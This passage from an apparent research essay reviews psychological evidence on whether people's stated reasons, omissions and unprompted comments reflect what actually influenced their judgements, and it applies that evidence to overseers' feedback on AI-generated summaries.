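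A better measure takes the whole scene into account. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, deleted objects from photographs one at a time and measured how much people's descriptions changed. In their example picture, someone is changing the batteries in a remote control. A sheet of blue paper stands out most, and the sunglasses are the most meaningful object out of context, but only deleting the remote changes the description much.

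Murlidaran and Eckstein then made 18 pairs of photographs in which a small alteration changed what was going on but hardly affected the contrast or meaning maps. Viewers looked in different places in the two versions, most often at people and at objects whose removal would change the description most. The come-to-mind view could be tested by making an error more prominent without making it more serious. This experiment did roughly the opposite, changing what mattered while keeping prominence nearly the same, and viewers' attention shifted accordingly.

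This is good evidence against the idea that people attend mainly to visual contrast. It is weaker evidence about comments, because looking at something isn't the same as mentioning it. More than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. And overseers can't look at the age limit missing from summary A, because it isn't on the page.

Research on which objects people name is closer to the question, but it has a circularity problem. Spain and Perona's *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others* (2008) describes an important object as one that could help someone identify or recreate the scene, and models how often and in what order people name objects. In *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (2012), Berg and colleagues use an object's size, position and type, and how likely it is to appear in that sort of scene, to try to predict whether people will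 describe it. But Spain and Perona estimate importance from people's lists of objects, and Berg and colleagues use what people describe as their proxy for importance. Because both approaches assume that unmentioned objects mattered less, neither can show it.

The deletion method has a milder form of the same problem. Hardly anyone describing a kitchen would mention the smoke alarm, so deleting it would leave the descriptions unchanged, and the method would count the alarm as irrelevant.

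### What goes without saying

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme use "reporting bias" for the gap between how common things are and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". A program that collected general facts from text found eyes as a human body part almost a million times, and spleens fewer than 1,600 times. Motorcycles crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes in the United States in 2006, yet motorcycle crashes appear less than half as often as plane crashes in the web text.

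Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with Grice's maxim of quantity. They hypothesize that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of what they say, but that they are more likely to mention something the more they value it, even if it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire, for example, will mention the houses destroyed but not the chipmunks. People both expect and value accuracy in a medical summary, so the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about whether they will mention it, and Gordon and Van Durme don't say which effect is stronger. The figures for breathing suggest that expectation can outweigh value, even for something vital.

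Word counts alone can't show that writers were thinking of their readers. Murder is also more vivid than breathing, so the counts would look much the same if people wrote down whatever came to mind. Better evidence is that writers reveal the unstated facts indirectly. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. These writers knew the fact and relied on the reader to know it too. Likewise, an overseer who writes that a summary "even gets the dose wrong" reveals that they expect at least a correct dose.

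Reporting bias also affects AI systems trained on what people write. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They argue from Grice's maxims that people writing captions will rarely count things, give their relative positions, mention what is absent, or describe what happened before or after. For example, people don't caption a photo of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots". They estimate that in LAION, a huge set of captioned web images, 1.7 percent of captions involve counting and at most 0.2 percent involve each of the other three. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent.

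Older models trained only on LAION did badly on the same things, scoring close to chance on positions and before-and-after questions and below chance on negation. Neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. Some commercial models from 2024 did much better. OpenAI's o1 got about 97 percent on positions and before-and-after questions, but 65 percent on negation. The companies keep their training data secret, so we can't tell how these models overcame the bias.

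In a smaller, more direct test of the link, Kamath and colleagues trained one model further on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 when 39 percent of the examples involved counting, but only to 50.7 when 6.9 percent did.

They also asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions, three of them adapted from existing datasets. This table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information:

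| What the instructions asked for | Positions | Counts | Absences | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description (COCO) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Counts and positions, among other things (LLaVA-1.5) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Counts and positions, among other things (PixMo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| All four kinds | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

(COCO's original instructions told people not to describe the past or future, so the low figure in its last column isn't purely a default.)

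Kamath and colleagues conclude that people could have given this information but left it out because nothing called for it. The table doesn't quite establish that, since an instruction would also help someone who hadn't thought of the information. A more useful finding is that making people write longer captions, without asking for anything in particular, produced more of the kinds of information they already tended to give and no more of the others. If people had only stopped too soon, the longer captions should have mentioned a few more absences. Writers may have seen no reason to mention them, but the result would be the same if absences never occurred to them without a cue.

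### Importance and presumed ignorance

On this view, then, whether an overseer mentions a feature depends on how much it matters and on how likely the overseer thinks it is that the reader doesn't know. A simple way to write this is

$$V_k = w_k\,(1-q_k)-c_k ,$$

where $V_k$ is the value of mentioning feature $k$, $w_k$ is how much the feature matters, $q_k$ is the overseer's probability that the reader already has it covered, and $c_k$ is the cost of mentioning it. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) has a related measure, the distance between the listener's beliefs before and after a remark, which is zero if the remark changes nothing.

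Suppose an overseer gives accuracy a weight of 2, clarity 0.5 and brevity 0.2. They are 95 percent sure that the developers have accuracy covered, but only 40 percent sure about clarity and 50 percent about brevity. Ignoring the effort of commenting, the value of mentioning a quality is its weight times the chance that it isn't covered. That is $2\times0.05=0.1$ for accuracy, $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ for clarity and $0.2\times0.5=0.1$ for brevity, so the overseer writes about clarity. Accuracy is no more worth mentioning than brevity, even though it matters ten times as much. If the overseer thought all three equally likely to be covered, the order of mention would match the order of importance.

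So mentions are the least reliable sign of importance for basic requirements, which people most readily assume everyone knows about. Mentions can also drop off over time while importance stays the same. If overseers complain about wrong doses for a week and then stop, it may be because they think the developers have understood. A developer who counted mentions would conclude that doses no longer mattered much.

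The overseer can also be wrong about the reader. Kamath and colleagues note that caption writers have little idea who will use their captions, and overseers often know as little about who will use their comments. An overseer probably imagines a person who knows that a medical summary mustn't drop an age limit. The developers may know this, but the reward model they train on the comments may not have learned it.

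People should still mention an expected feature when it is missing. Gordon and Van Durme note that people seldom say a Canadian was born in Canada, but they do describe one as "Egyptian-born". An overseer who spots a false claim should likewise report it, however obvious it is that claims should be true. But if every summary the overseers see is accurate, they may never mention accuracy, even though they would object at once to an inaccurate one.

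## The view that stated reasons are reconstructed after the judgement

On the view that people reconstruct their reasons after a judgement, overseers may know much less than they think about what influenced their judgement. An overseer who picked summary A only because they read it second could still write "Clearer, and gets to the point", which is a sensible reason to prefer A. Overseers who forget a feature, or who omit it because the reader already knows about it, still know something about what influenced them.

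### Plausible reasons

In the classic argument for this view, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson claim that people explain a judgement by working out what might plausibly have caused it, not by observing the mental process that produced it. To do this, they use theories about causes that they mostly share with the people around them. This feels like looking inward, so they don't notice that they are inferring the cause.

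Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a survey of shoppers. Fifty-two people looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers asked about it directly. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but they can't explain a preference between identical pairs. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the shoppers were used to looking at everything before choosing, which favoured the pair they saw last.

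Shoppers who were asked directly about position still denied that it had influenced them. If they had simply failed to think of it, the question should have prompted some to acknowledge it, so their denials are some evidence against the view that people mention what comes to mind first. However, Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the influence to avoid looking silly.

Another of their experiments is closer to an open comment. They had 81 students memorize word pairs, some of them chosen to influence later answers. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known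 brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs specifically, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. However, for some words far more students claimed an influence than the pairs could have influenced, so asking directly produced at least some false reports.

People also credit things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had added to the emotional impact.

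None of this proves that people *infer* their reasons, since they might observe their own minds badly. For that, Nisbett and Wilson rely on a comparison with outsiders, from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Participants read a job applicant's file and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts between files, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. Readers then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such facts would affect ratings of this kind. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

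| Quality rated | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers' explanations of their judgements closely matched those of outsiders, whether or not the explanations were accurate. Readers explained their judgements of intelligence accurately, Nisbett and Wilson argue, because everyone knows that good grades should raise such a judgement. On this account, even an accurate explanation needn't come from introspection. They propose crediting people with awareness of their reasons only when people describe those reasons better than an outsider could.

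The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation covers just five facts, so one unusual fact could change it a lot. The researchers also averaged over all the readers before comparing. If one reader disliked clumsiness, another didn't mind it, and both knew this about themselves, the averages would hide their self-knowledge.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible causes. An overseer who rejects a summary for an obvious false claim meets these conditions, but one whose choice depended on which summary came first does not. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen and to credit something that did. An overseer who felt uneasy about summary A because it lacked an age limit might therefore blame its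 tone.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people was wrong about its reasons, but rarely that a particular person was. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complain that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's famous article, and offer their own work on "choice blindness" as one.

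In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials (13 percent). Including those who said afterwards that something had been wrong raises the figure to at most 26 percent.

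People's explanations for the swapped faces were about as long, detailed and confident as those for their real choices. Some people praised features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been the reasons for their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as the woman's smile, even though the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people rating AI output. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that called it their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected in 18 of 200 cases (9 percent). They drew on the swapped response in 42 explanations (21 percent) and on the one they had actually chosen in 69 (34.5 percent). The other 71 were too vague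 to trace to either, like "Good response. I like it".

One participant had preferred an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised this answer for being "specific and accurate". A developer would take that comment as evidence that the overseer valued accuracy and had found it in this answer.

Still, of the explanations that Wu could trace, 69 came from the real choice and 42 from the swapped text. This suggests that people often remember something about why they chose, even when they don't notice the swap or don't object to it. Nine participants objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so people who don't object have sometimes noticed the swap.

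The other 42 show that people can invent reasons, but not how often they do so when nobody deceives them. A participant who believes the heading and looks for merits in the text below it reasons sensibly from false information. In ordinary feedback, the overseer sees the text they actually chose, so the merits they find on a second look may well be the ones that swayed them the first time. Johansson and colleagues mention the idea that invention is the norm, but only as a radical reading of their results.

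Wu's participants may also not have cared much which response won. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Wu's page showed one response at a time, while professional annotation platforms often show both at once, which should make a swap much easier to spot.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

People can also forget reasons they once had. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguish judgements people form as information arrives from judgements they compute from memory. An interviewer who knows they must rate a candidate forms an impression early and adjusts it with each answer. A receptionist who is unexpectedly asked for an opinion the next day must recall what the candidate said and base a verdict on that.

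The receptionist judges from memory, so anything forgotten can't affect the verdict or the reasons given for it, and the two should match. The interviewer judges during the interview and can remember the verdict after forgetting the answers behind it. In line with this, Hastie and Park report a direct correlation between memory and judgement when people judge from memory, and usually none when they judge as they go.

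The difference is easy to see with two summaries. Suppose B includes the age limit, which adds 2 points to its score relative to A, but B loses 0.7 for length and 0.5 for stiffness. An overseer who keeps a running impression ends up with

$$r_B-r_A = 2-0.7-0.5 = 0.8,$$

and prefers B with a probability of 69 percent under the Bradley–Terry formula. If they have forgotten the age limit by the time they write the comment, they still prefer B, but everything they remember counts against it. They will probably look for something nice to say about B. If they had formed no impression and judged from what they remembered, the difference would be −1.2 and the probability of preferring B would fall to 23 percent. Their stated reasons would then match their judgement, but the judgement would be worse.

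Overseers usually know they will have to choose, so they probably judge as they read. Forgetting should matter less when both texts are short and still on the screen than when an overseer rates a long conversation at the end and no longer remembers which turn annoyed them.

Researchers have since questioned how independent judgement is of memory. Most of the evidence that the two are separate came from testing people's recall of the original information. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, compared this recall with a measure of memory that people generated themselves, which was meant to capture what they had in mind when judging, and found that only the second was related to their judgements. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* also finds a link after measuring memory more fully than Hastie and Park did. This is mildly encouraging for comments,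 because an overseer who couldn't reproduce much of a summary might still remember what they thought of it.

### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson had made their claim almost impossible to refute, because they could attribute any accurate report to a theory that happened to be right. They also objected that the experiments measured a fact's influence by comparing groups of people, although each participant belonged to only one group. A student who read *Rabbit, Run* with the messy crib had not read the version without it, and had to imagine that version to answer the question. A wrong guess about it doesn't show that the student was mistaken about their own thoughts while reading. Smith and Miller thought it more useful to ask when people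 have access to their mental processes than whether they do.

The stocking experiment has a similar problem. A shopper may have compared the pairs carefully and found the last one slightly smoother. If so, the shopper can report the comparison, but can't observe that the last pair would have seemed smoother whichever pair it was. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

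That may defend introspection, but it doesn't help developers much, because they want to know which features caused the preference so that they can produce more of them. If a summary's position made it *seem* clearer, an overseer who writes "clearer" has reported their experience honestly but misled the developers about the cause.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon offered a more practical reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report information while they are paying attention to it and shortly afterwards, while it remains in short-term memory. Reports are therefore most reliable when people say what they are thinking as they work, and next most reliable when they report it immediately afterwards. They become less reliable when the questioner asks about something people never attended to, waits too long, or asks for explanations and generalizations, which people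 have to infer.

An overseer who mutters "that dose looks odd" while reading gives the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon trust. A comment box at the end of the task is a mixed case. The overseer usually fills it in soon after choosing, but has to explain why they preferred a summary, which invites the theorizing that Nisbett and Wilson described. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were also about why, so their results don't rule out more accurate reports under more favourable conditions. They accept that interrupting people in the middle of a judgement, or coaching them to watch their own thinking, might yield more accurate answers.

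### People who knew their own weights

The best recent evidence against reconstruction comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They argue that earlier researchers underestimated people's self-knowledge, partly because they assumed that everyone weighs all of an option's attributes and adds up the results. Many people use shortcuts instead, and someone who accurately describes a shortcut will look mistaken if the researcher has fitted the wrong model.

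Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes. Two of these used hypothetical rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. The researchers then worked out from the choices how much weight each person had given each attribute.

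For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine inferred from the person's choices. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

Many participants had an easy task, though. About half of those choosing homes, and 15 percent of those choosing films, relied on a single attribute. Someone like this has a weight of 1 on that attribute and 0 on the other eight. If they name the right attribute, the correlation is 1. If they name a wrong one and nothing else, the average product of the two sets of weights is 0, and the correlation is

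$$r=\frac{0-\left(\tfrac19\right)^2}{\tfrac19-\left(\tfrac19\right)^2}=-\frac18 .$$

Single-attribute participants therefore score either 1 or about −0.13, and most scored 1. Without them, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, so they raised the results but don't account for them. People might also have scored well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. To check this, Morris and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The averages fell to 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so for films, accuracy about the attributes that mattered most was fairly modest.

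The other two studies used Nisbett and Wilson's own test. Each of 421 observers watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then described how that person had chosen, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants themselves. The participants' reports also explained twice as much of the variation in the inferred weights for homes, and five times as much for films. The observers did worse than the participants even though they had far more information than the outsiders in the job-applicant experiment, who saw no choices.

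Direct introspection is the obvious explanation for accurate reports, but people may also draw on what they already know about themselves. Someone may know from years of flat-hunting that they hate traffic, and Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people have private knowledge of their own tastes. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched. The researchers don't regard the question as settled. The source of the accuracy hardly matters to developers, since an accurate report is useful either way.

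People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly identified all the shortcuts they had or hadn't used, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance. Accuracy about weights also varied widely between people. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, explained the variation, so developers would find it hard to identify reliable overseers in advance.

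These results don't contradict the stocking experiment. The participants saw the nine attributes in a table, and all nine were sensible reasons for choosing a home or a film. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate under these conditions, though not more accurate than observers. The participants weren't asked whether the side of the screen a home appeared on affected their choice, and the researchers excluded anyone who had chosen the same side more than 80 percent of the time. A person could have reported all nine weights perfectly and still have slightly favored homes on the right.

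### Choosing a school

A year earlier, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had used a similar method and reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. Participants chose 14 times among three hypothetical high schools, described by seven attributes such as graduation rate and average test scores. They then stated what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. The correlations between stated weights and weights inferred from choices averaged 0.52 in the first study, 0.54 in a second with only parents of high-school-aged children, and 0.48 in a third with less academic attributes. Simple importance ratings correlated less strongly with the inferred weights, at about 0.4. Parents were no better at reporting their weights than a mixed group that included people without children.

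The 0.54 for schools and the 0.80 for homes measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that people know themselves less well when they choose schools. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute. The second method tests whether those who say they care more about graduation rates than others do really give them more weight.

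Suppose one parent's choices imply weights of 60 percent on graduation rate, 30 percent on test scores and 10 percent on spending, but the parent reports 50, 40 and 10. A second parent's choices imply 50, 40 and 10, but that parent reports 60, 30 and 10. Each parent's reported weights correlate with the weights implied by their own choices at about 0.92. Yet the parent who gives graduation rate more weight reports giving it less, so comparing their reports gets the difference between them backwards. People can know roughly what matters to them while knowing little about how they differ from others. An average reward for everybody depends more on the first kind of knowledge, while a system that adapts to individual users needs both.

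Cash and Oppenheimer's inferred weights were also less certain, because they came from 14 choices instead of 100. To allow for this, the researchers simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. Even with this perfect self-knowledge, the correlations were only 0.77 to 0.79, so 0.54 should be compared with 0.77 rather than 1. However, the simulation left out mistakes such as misreading a number or clicking too fast, which would lower the correlation for real people even if they knew their weights exactly.

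The stated and inferred weights would have led to different schools in 16 to 21 percent of the choices across all the studies. In the other four-fifths or so, they would have led to the same school. Cash and Oppenheimer emphasize the disagreement because they worry about parents choosing the wrong school. For a developer with no other evidence, stated weights that lead to the same choice this often would be quite useful.

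In the final study, Cash and Oppenheimer gave some participants an extra attribute, an overall grade for each school from a fictional rating website. These participants consistently understated how much weight they gave it. Judging by their choices, they gave the grade between 12 and 17 percent of the weight on average, depending on the version of the study, but they reported giving it only 6 to 12 percent. They may not have noticed how much they relied on it, or may have thought that a parent ought to look at the details. Overseers might similarly understate how much a summary's confident tone or tidy layout influenced them.

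### From ratings to comments

In both lines of research, participants gave prompted reports of their weights by rating attributes that the researchers had supplied. An overseer with an empty comment box has to recall the features as well as judge them, and recalling items is generally harder than recognizing them on a list. Morris and colleagues' participants had also seen the same nine attributes in 100 tables before they answered, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Overseers reading two summaries have no such table, so they have to notice for themselves that the summaries differ on an age limit before they can give it any weight.

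The results therefore support asking overseers to rate a list of features, provided the list includes the features that influenced them. The results do not cover what overseers mention unprompted. An overseer could know very well how much accuracy mattered and still not write about it, for either of the reasons described under the other two views.

Morris and colleagues collected some of the missing evidence. Participants described in their own words how they had made their choices before they saw the rating questions, but Morris and colleagues don't analyse these descriptions in the paper. Comparing the descriptions with the weights inferred from the same people's choices would show whether the attributes people left out had mattered less. The test would be a favourable one, since participants were so familiar with the attributes by then.

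A harder test would apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard to comments on AI output. Researchers could tell an outsider which of two summaries an overseer preferred and ask the outsider to write the comment the overseer probably wrote. They could then see whether the outsider's comment or the overseer's own better predicted what the overseer chose when a single feature changed. If the outsider's comment did as well, developers would have learned nothing from the overseer's explanation that they couldn't have guessed from the choice.

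## Whether what people leave out matters less to them

To test whether people leave out what matters less to them, we need to know which features each person names unprompted and how important that person judges every feature to be after seeing the full list. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports both for business students. The students listed what they wanted from a school or a job, which they should have known at least as well as overseers know what they want from a summary.

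### Listing, ticking and matching

In Study 1, full-time MBA students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school and wrote down every objective they considered relevant to the choice, on a page with 19 blank lines. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of 28, which included "geographic location" and "availability of electives", and matched these to what they had written. Bond and colleagues counted a ticked objective as listed if it matched something the student had written, and otherwise as recognised only. Finally, the students ranked their ten most important objectives.

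Study 2 repeated this with executive MBA students, who circled their top ten and ranked them by email about a week later. The students in Study 3 were choosing a summer internship and had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. They later used a scale of 1 to 9 to rate every objective they had ticked, instead of ranking a top ten.

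| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students included | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Listed unprompted | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Had not listed their top objective | 10% | 35% | no ranking |
| Had not listed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |

In all three studies, students listed fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. In Study 3, they gave the objectives they had listed an average rating of 7.4, and those they had ticked but not listed an average of 6.8. Bond and colleagues conclude that the objectives people omit are almost as important to them as the ones they list.

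### What the averages hide

Study 1 shows a clearer link between listing and importance. On average, students had listed 3.6 of their top five objectives (72 percent) and recognised the other 1.4 only from the master list. They had listed 2.4 of their remaining 8.6 relevant objectives (28 percent). These shares are approximate because students also wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the master list, and some of those may have reached the top five. Even if we count all 1.8 as relevant, students listed only about 40 percent of their less important objectives.

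Someone reading a list of objectives would want to know how likely a missing one is to be among the most important. A relevant objective had a 37 percent chance of being in a student's top five (5 out of 13.6). If the student hadn't listed it, the chance was about half that, at 18 percent (1.4 out of 7.6). Anyone who gave no weight to unlisted objectives would have ignored, on average, more than a quarter of a student's top five.

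Seventy-one percent of students missed at least one of their top five, which is roughly what we should expect if they had a 72 percent chance of listing each one. If those chances were independent, $0.72^5$, or 19 percent, of students would have listed all five, and 81 percent would have missed at least one.

The similar ratings in Study 3 are also misleading, because students rated only the objectives they had ticked, plus two that the researchers added. The master list had 29 objectives, so the average student neither listed nor ticked about 14 of them. Those are omissions too, and presumably they mattered least. One of the added objectives, "helps me improve my communication skills", gives a rough idea of how little. Only five students had ticked it, and its average rating was 4.7. If the other unticked objectives had received the same rating, the average for everything a student failed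 to list would have been

$$\frac{7.9\times 6.8+14.2\times 4.7}{7.9+14.2}\approx 5.5,$$

compared with 7.4 for the listed objectives. This is a guess, since it extrapolates from a single objective. But a developer reading an overseer's comment faces the same mixture, because the comment doesn't show which of the missing features the overseer would have ticked.

Study 2 suggests otherwise. If listing had nothing to do with importance, about 54 percent of the students would have failed to list their top objective. Only 35 percent did, so there is still a link. However, the average student recognised but had not listed 3.8 of their top ten objectives, so one picked at random from the ten would have been unlisted about 38 percent of the time. Students' lists helped to separate their top ten from the rest, but gave almost no indication of which of the ten would come first.

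### Whether the omissions are real

Bond and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the omissions. If it did, the students who listed the fewest objectives should have recognised the most, but the correlation between the number listed and the number recognised was slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because a conscientious student may both write more and tick more. Study 3 provides better evidence. Its students had a week to prepare and a real internship at stake, yet they listed 46 percent of their relevant objectives, about the same as students in Study 1, who finished the whole study in a quarter of an hour.

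Bond and colleagues also describe 12 executives setting objectives for Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. A researcher interviewed each one for about an hour, asking about customers, shareholders and other groups in turn. On average, they mentioned 14 of the 39 objectives in the combined list, or 36 percent. The group later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. But the executives didn't individually mark which objectives they held, so some may have accepted a colleague's idea without having had it in mind all along. The case suggests that motivated experts give incomplete lists, but it doesn't show how much they forgot.

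Another objection is that people overrate whatever a researcher puts in front of them. The ratings in Study 3 are some evidence against this. Bond and colleagues had added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to make sure that students were paying attention. No student had mentioned it, and it received 2.9 out of 9. Recognised objectives received 6.8, well above both this and the 4.7 for communication skills, so students weren't rating everything highly. Still, they had already ticked the recognised objectives and may have wanted to be consistent. Seeing an objective on the list may also have made it more important to them, since Weingarten and Hutchinson found that drawing attention to a product's attributes made people give those attributes more weight when valuing it. The ratings of the two added objectives can't rule out a modest effect of this kind.

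Students might also have overrated their own objectives, either to look competent or because they assumed that anything they had thought of must matter. Bond and colleagues added the week's delay in Study 2 so that students would be less likely to remember which objectives they had written. With the delay, 35 percent of students had omitted their top objective, up from 10 percent, which fits this explanation. But the executive students in Study 2 also wrote shorter lists, averaging 5.9 objectives compared with 7.4. They may have ranked their objectives carelessly too, and random errors in the ranking would make listed and recognised objectives look more alike. The whole rise therefore can't be attributed to the delay.

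The matching step could have biased the results in either direction. Some students matched generously, and one paired an objective about "multicultural and multidisciplinary" coworkers with the chance to interact with senior managers. Bond and colleagues accepted such matches, so they probably undercounted omissions. But researchers are also likely to find more omissions when they divide a list more finely. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. A student who had written "good for my career" could match it to all three, but one who matched it only to the first would seem to have forgotten the others.

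### Similar tests in planning and maternity care

*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) found larger omissions among 71 people involved in decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. They named an average of 3.3 objectives with simple brainstorming and reached 12 with a master list. *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight* (Wyss, Inauen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Haag's participants rated the objectives they had thought of themselves as significantly more important than those they recognised on the list. Only 11 percent had missed their most important objective, close to the 10 percent in Bond and colleagues' first study.

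Wyss and colleagues used the same method with seven women with a higher body weight, nine midwives and five obstetricians. Participants wrote down their goals for childbirth care, picked from a list of 18 the important ones they had missed, and rated them all within a few days. The researchers then grouped the goals into eight broad ones. On average, participants had thought of 82 percent of their broad goals without the list, a far higher share than the business students had.

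Wyss and colleagues suggest that people found goals easily because there is already wide agreement about what good childbirth care involves. The way the goals were grouped may also have helped. Nine of the 18 goals on the list, including privacy, dignity and involvement in decisions, belonged to one broad goal, a positive experience of care. Participants counted as having thought of that broad goal if they wrote down any of the nine, and all 21 participants wrote down at least one.

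On a scale from 0 to 4, participants gave the goals they had thought of themselves an average rating of 3.17, compared with 2.80 for the goals they recognised. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to treat this as evidence that the two were equally important. As a share of the rating scale, the gap was slightly larger than in Study 3.

Participants gave their highest ratings to low complication rates for mothers and babies, yet about 15 percent of those who included these goals did so only after seeing the list. Wyss and colleagues suggest that people in maternity care may assume every available option is medically safe, and so think about other benefits. Similarly, an overseer may never mention accuracy because a summary is obviously supposed to be accurate. The explanation is only a suggestion, though, because the researchers don't report asking participants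 why they left safety out.

### Naming the most important problem

Political scientists have argued about a similar question for decades. Pollsters ask voters to name the most important problem facing the country, and researchers have often used the answers to measure which issues matter most to voters. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objects that this confuses how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. Put simply, voter $i$ considers issue $j$ an important problem to the degree

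$$IP_{ij}=b_{ij}\,|S_{ij}-Q_j|,$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the importance of the issue to the voter, $S_{ij}$ is what the voter wants and $Q_j$ is what the voter is getting. The voter names the issue with the highest product.

Suppose a voter gives defence a weight of 0.6 and the economy 0.4. If defence is 1 point away from what they want and the economy is 3 points away, multiplying weight by distance gives 0.6 for defence and 1.2 for the economy, so they name the economy. If the economy recovers until it is only 1 point away, its product falls to 0.4 and they name defence, although neither defence nor how much they care about either issue has changed. The formula resembles Myers and Alpert's account of car safety, which buyers consider important but which rarely decides a purchase.

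Wlezien tested the idea with Gallup polls, using leading economic indicators to measure economic problems and Americans' dislike of Russia to measure threats to national security. Between 1973 and 2000, these two measures explained about 73 percent of the variation over time in how many people named economic problems, and nearly 60 percent for foreign affairs. When the economy worsened, fewer people named defence or problems outside both areas.

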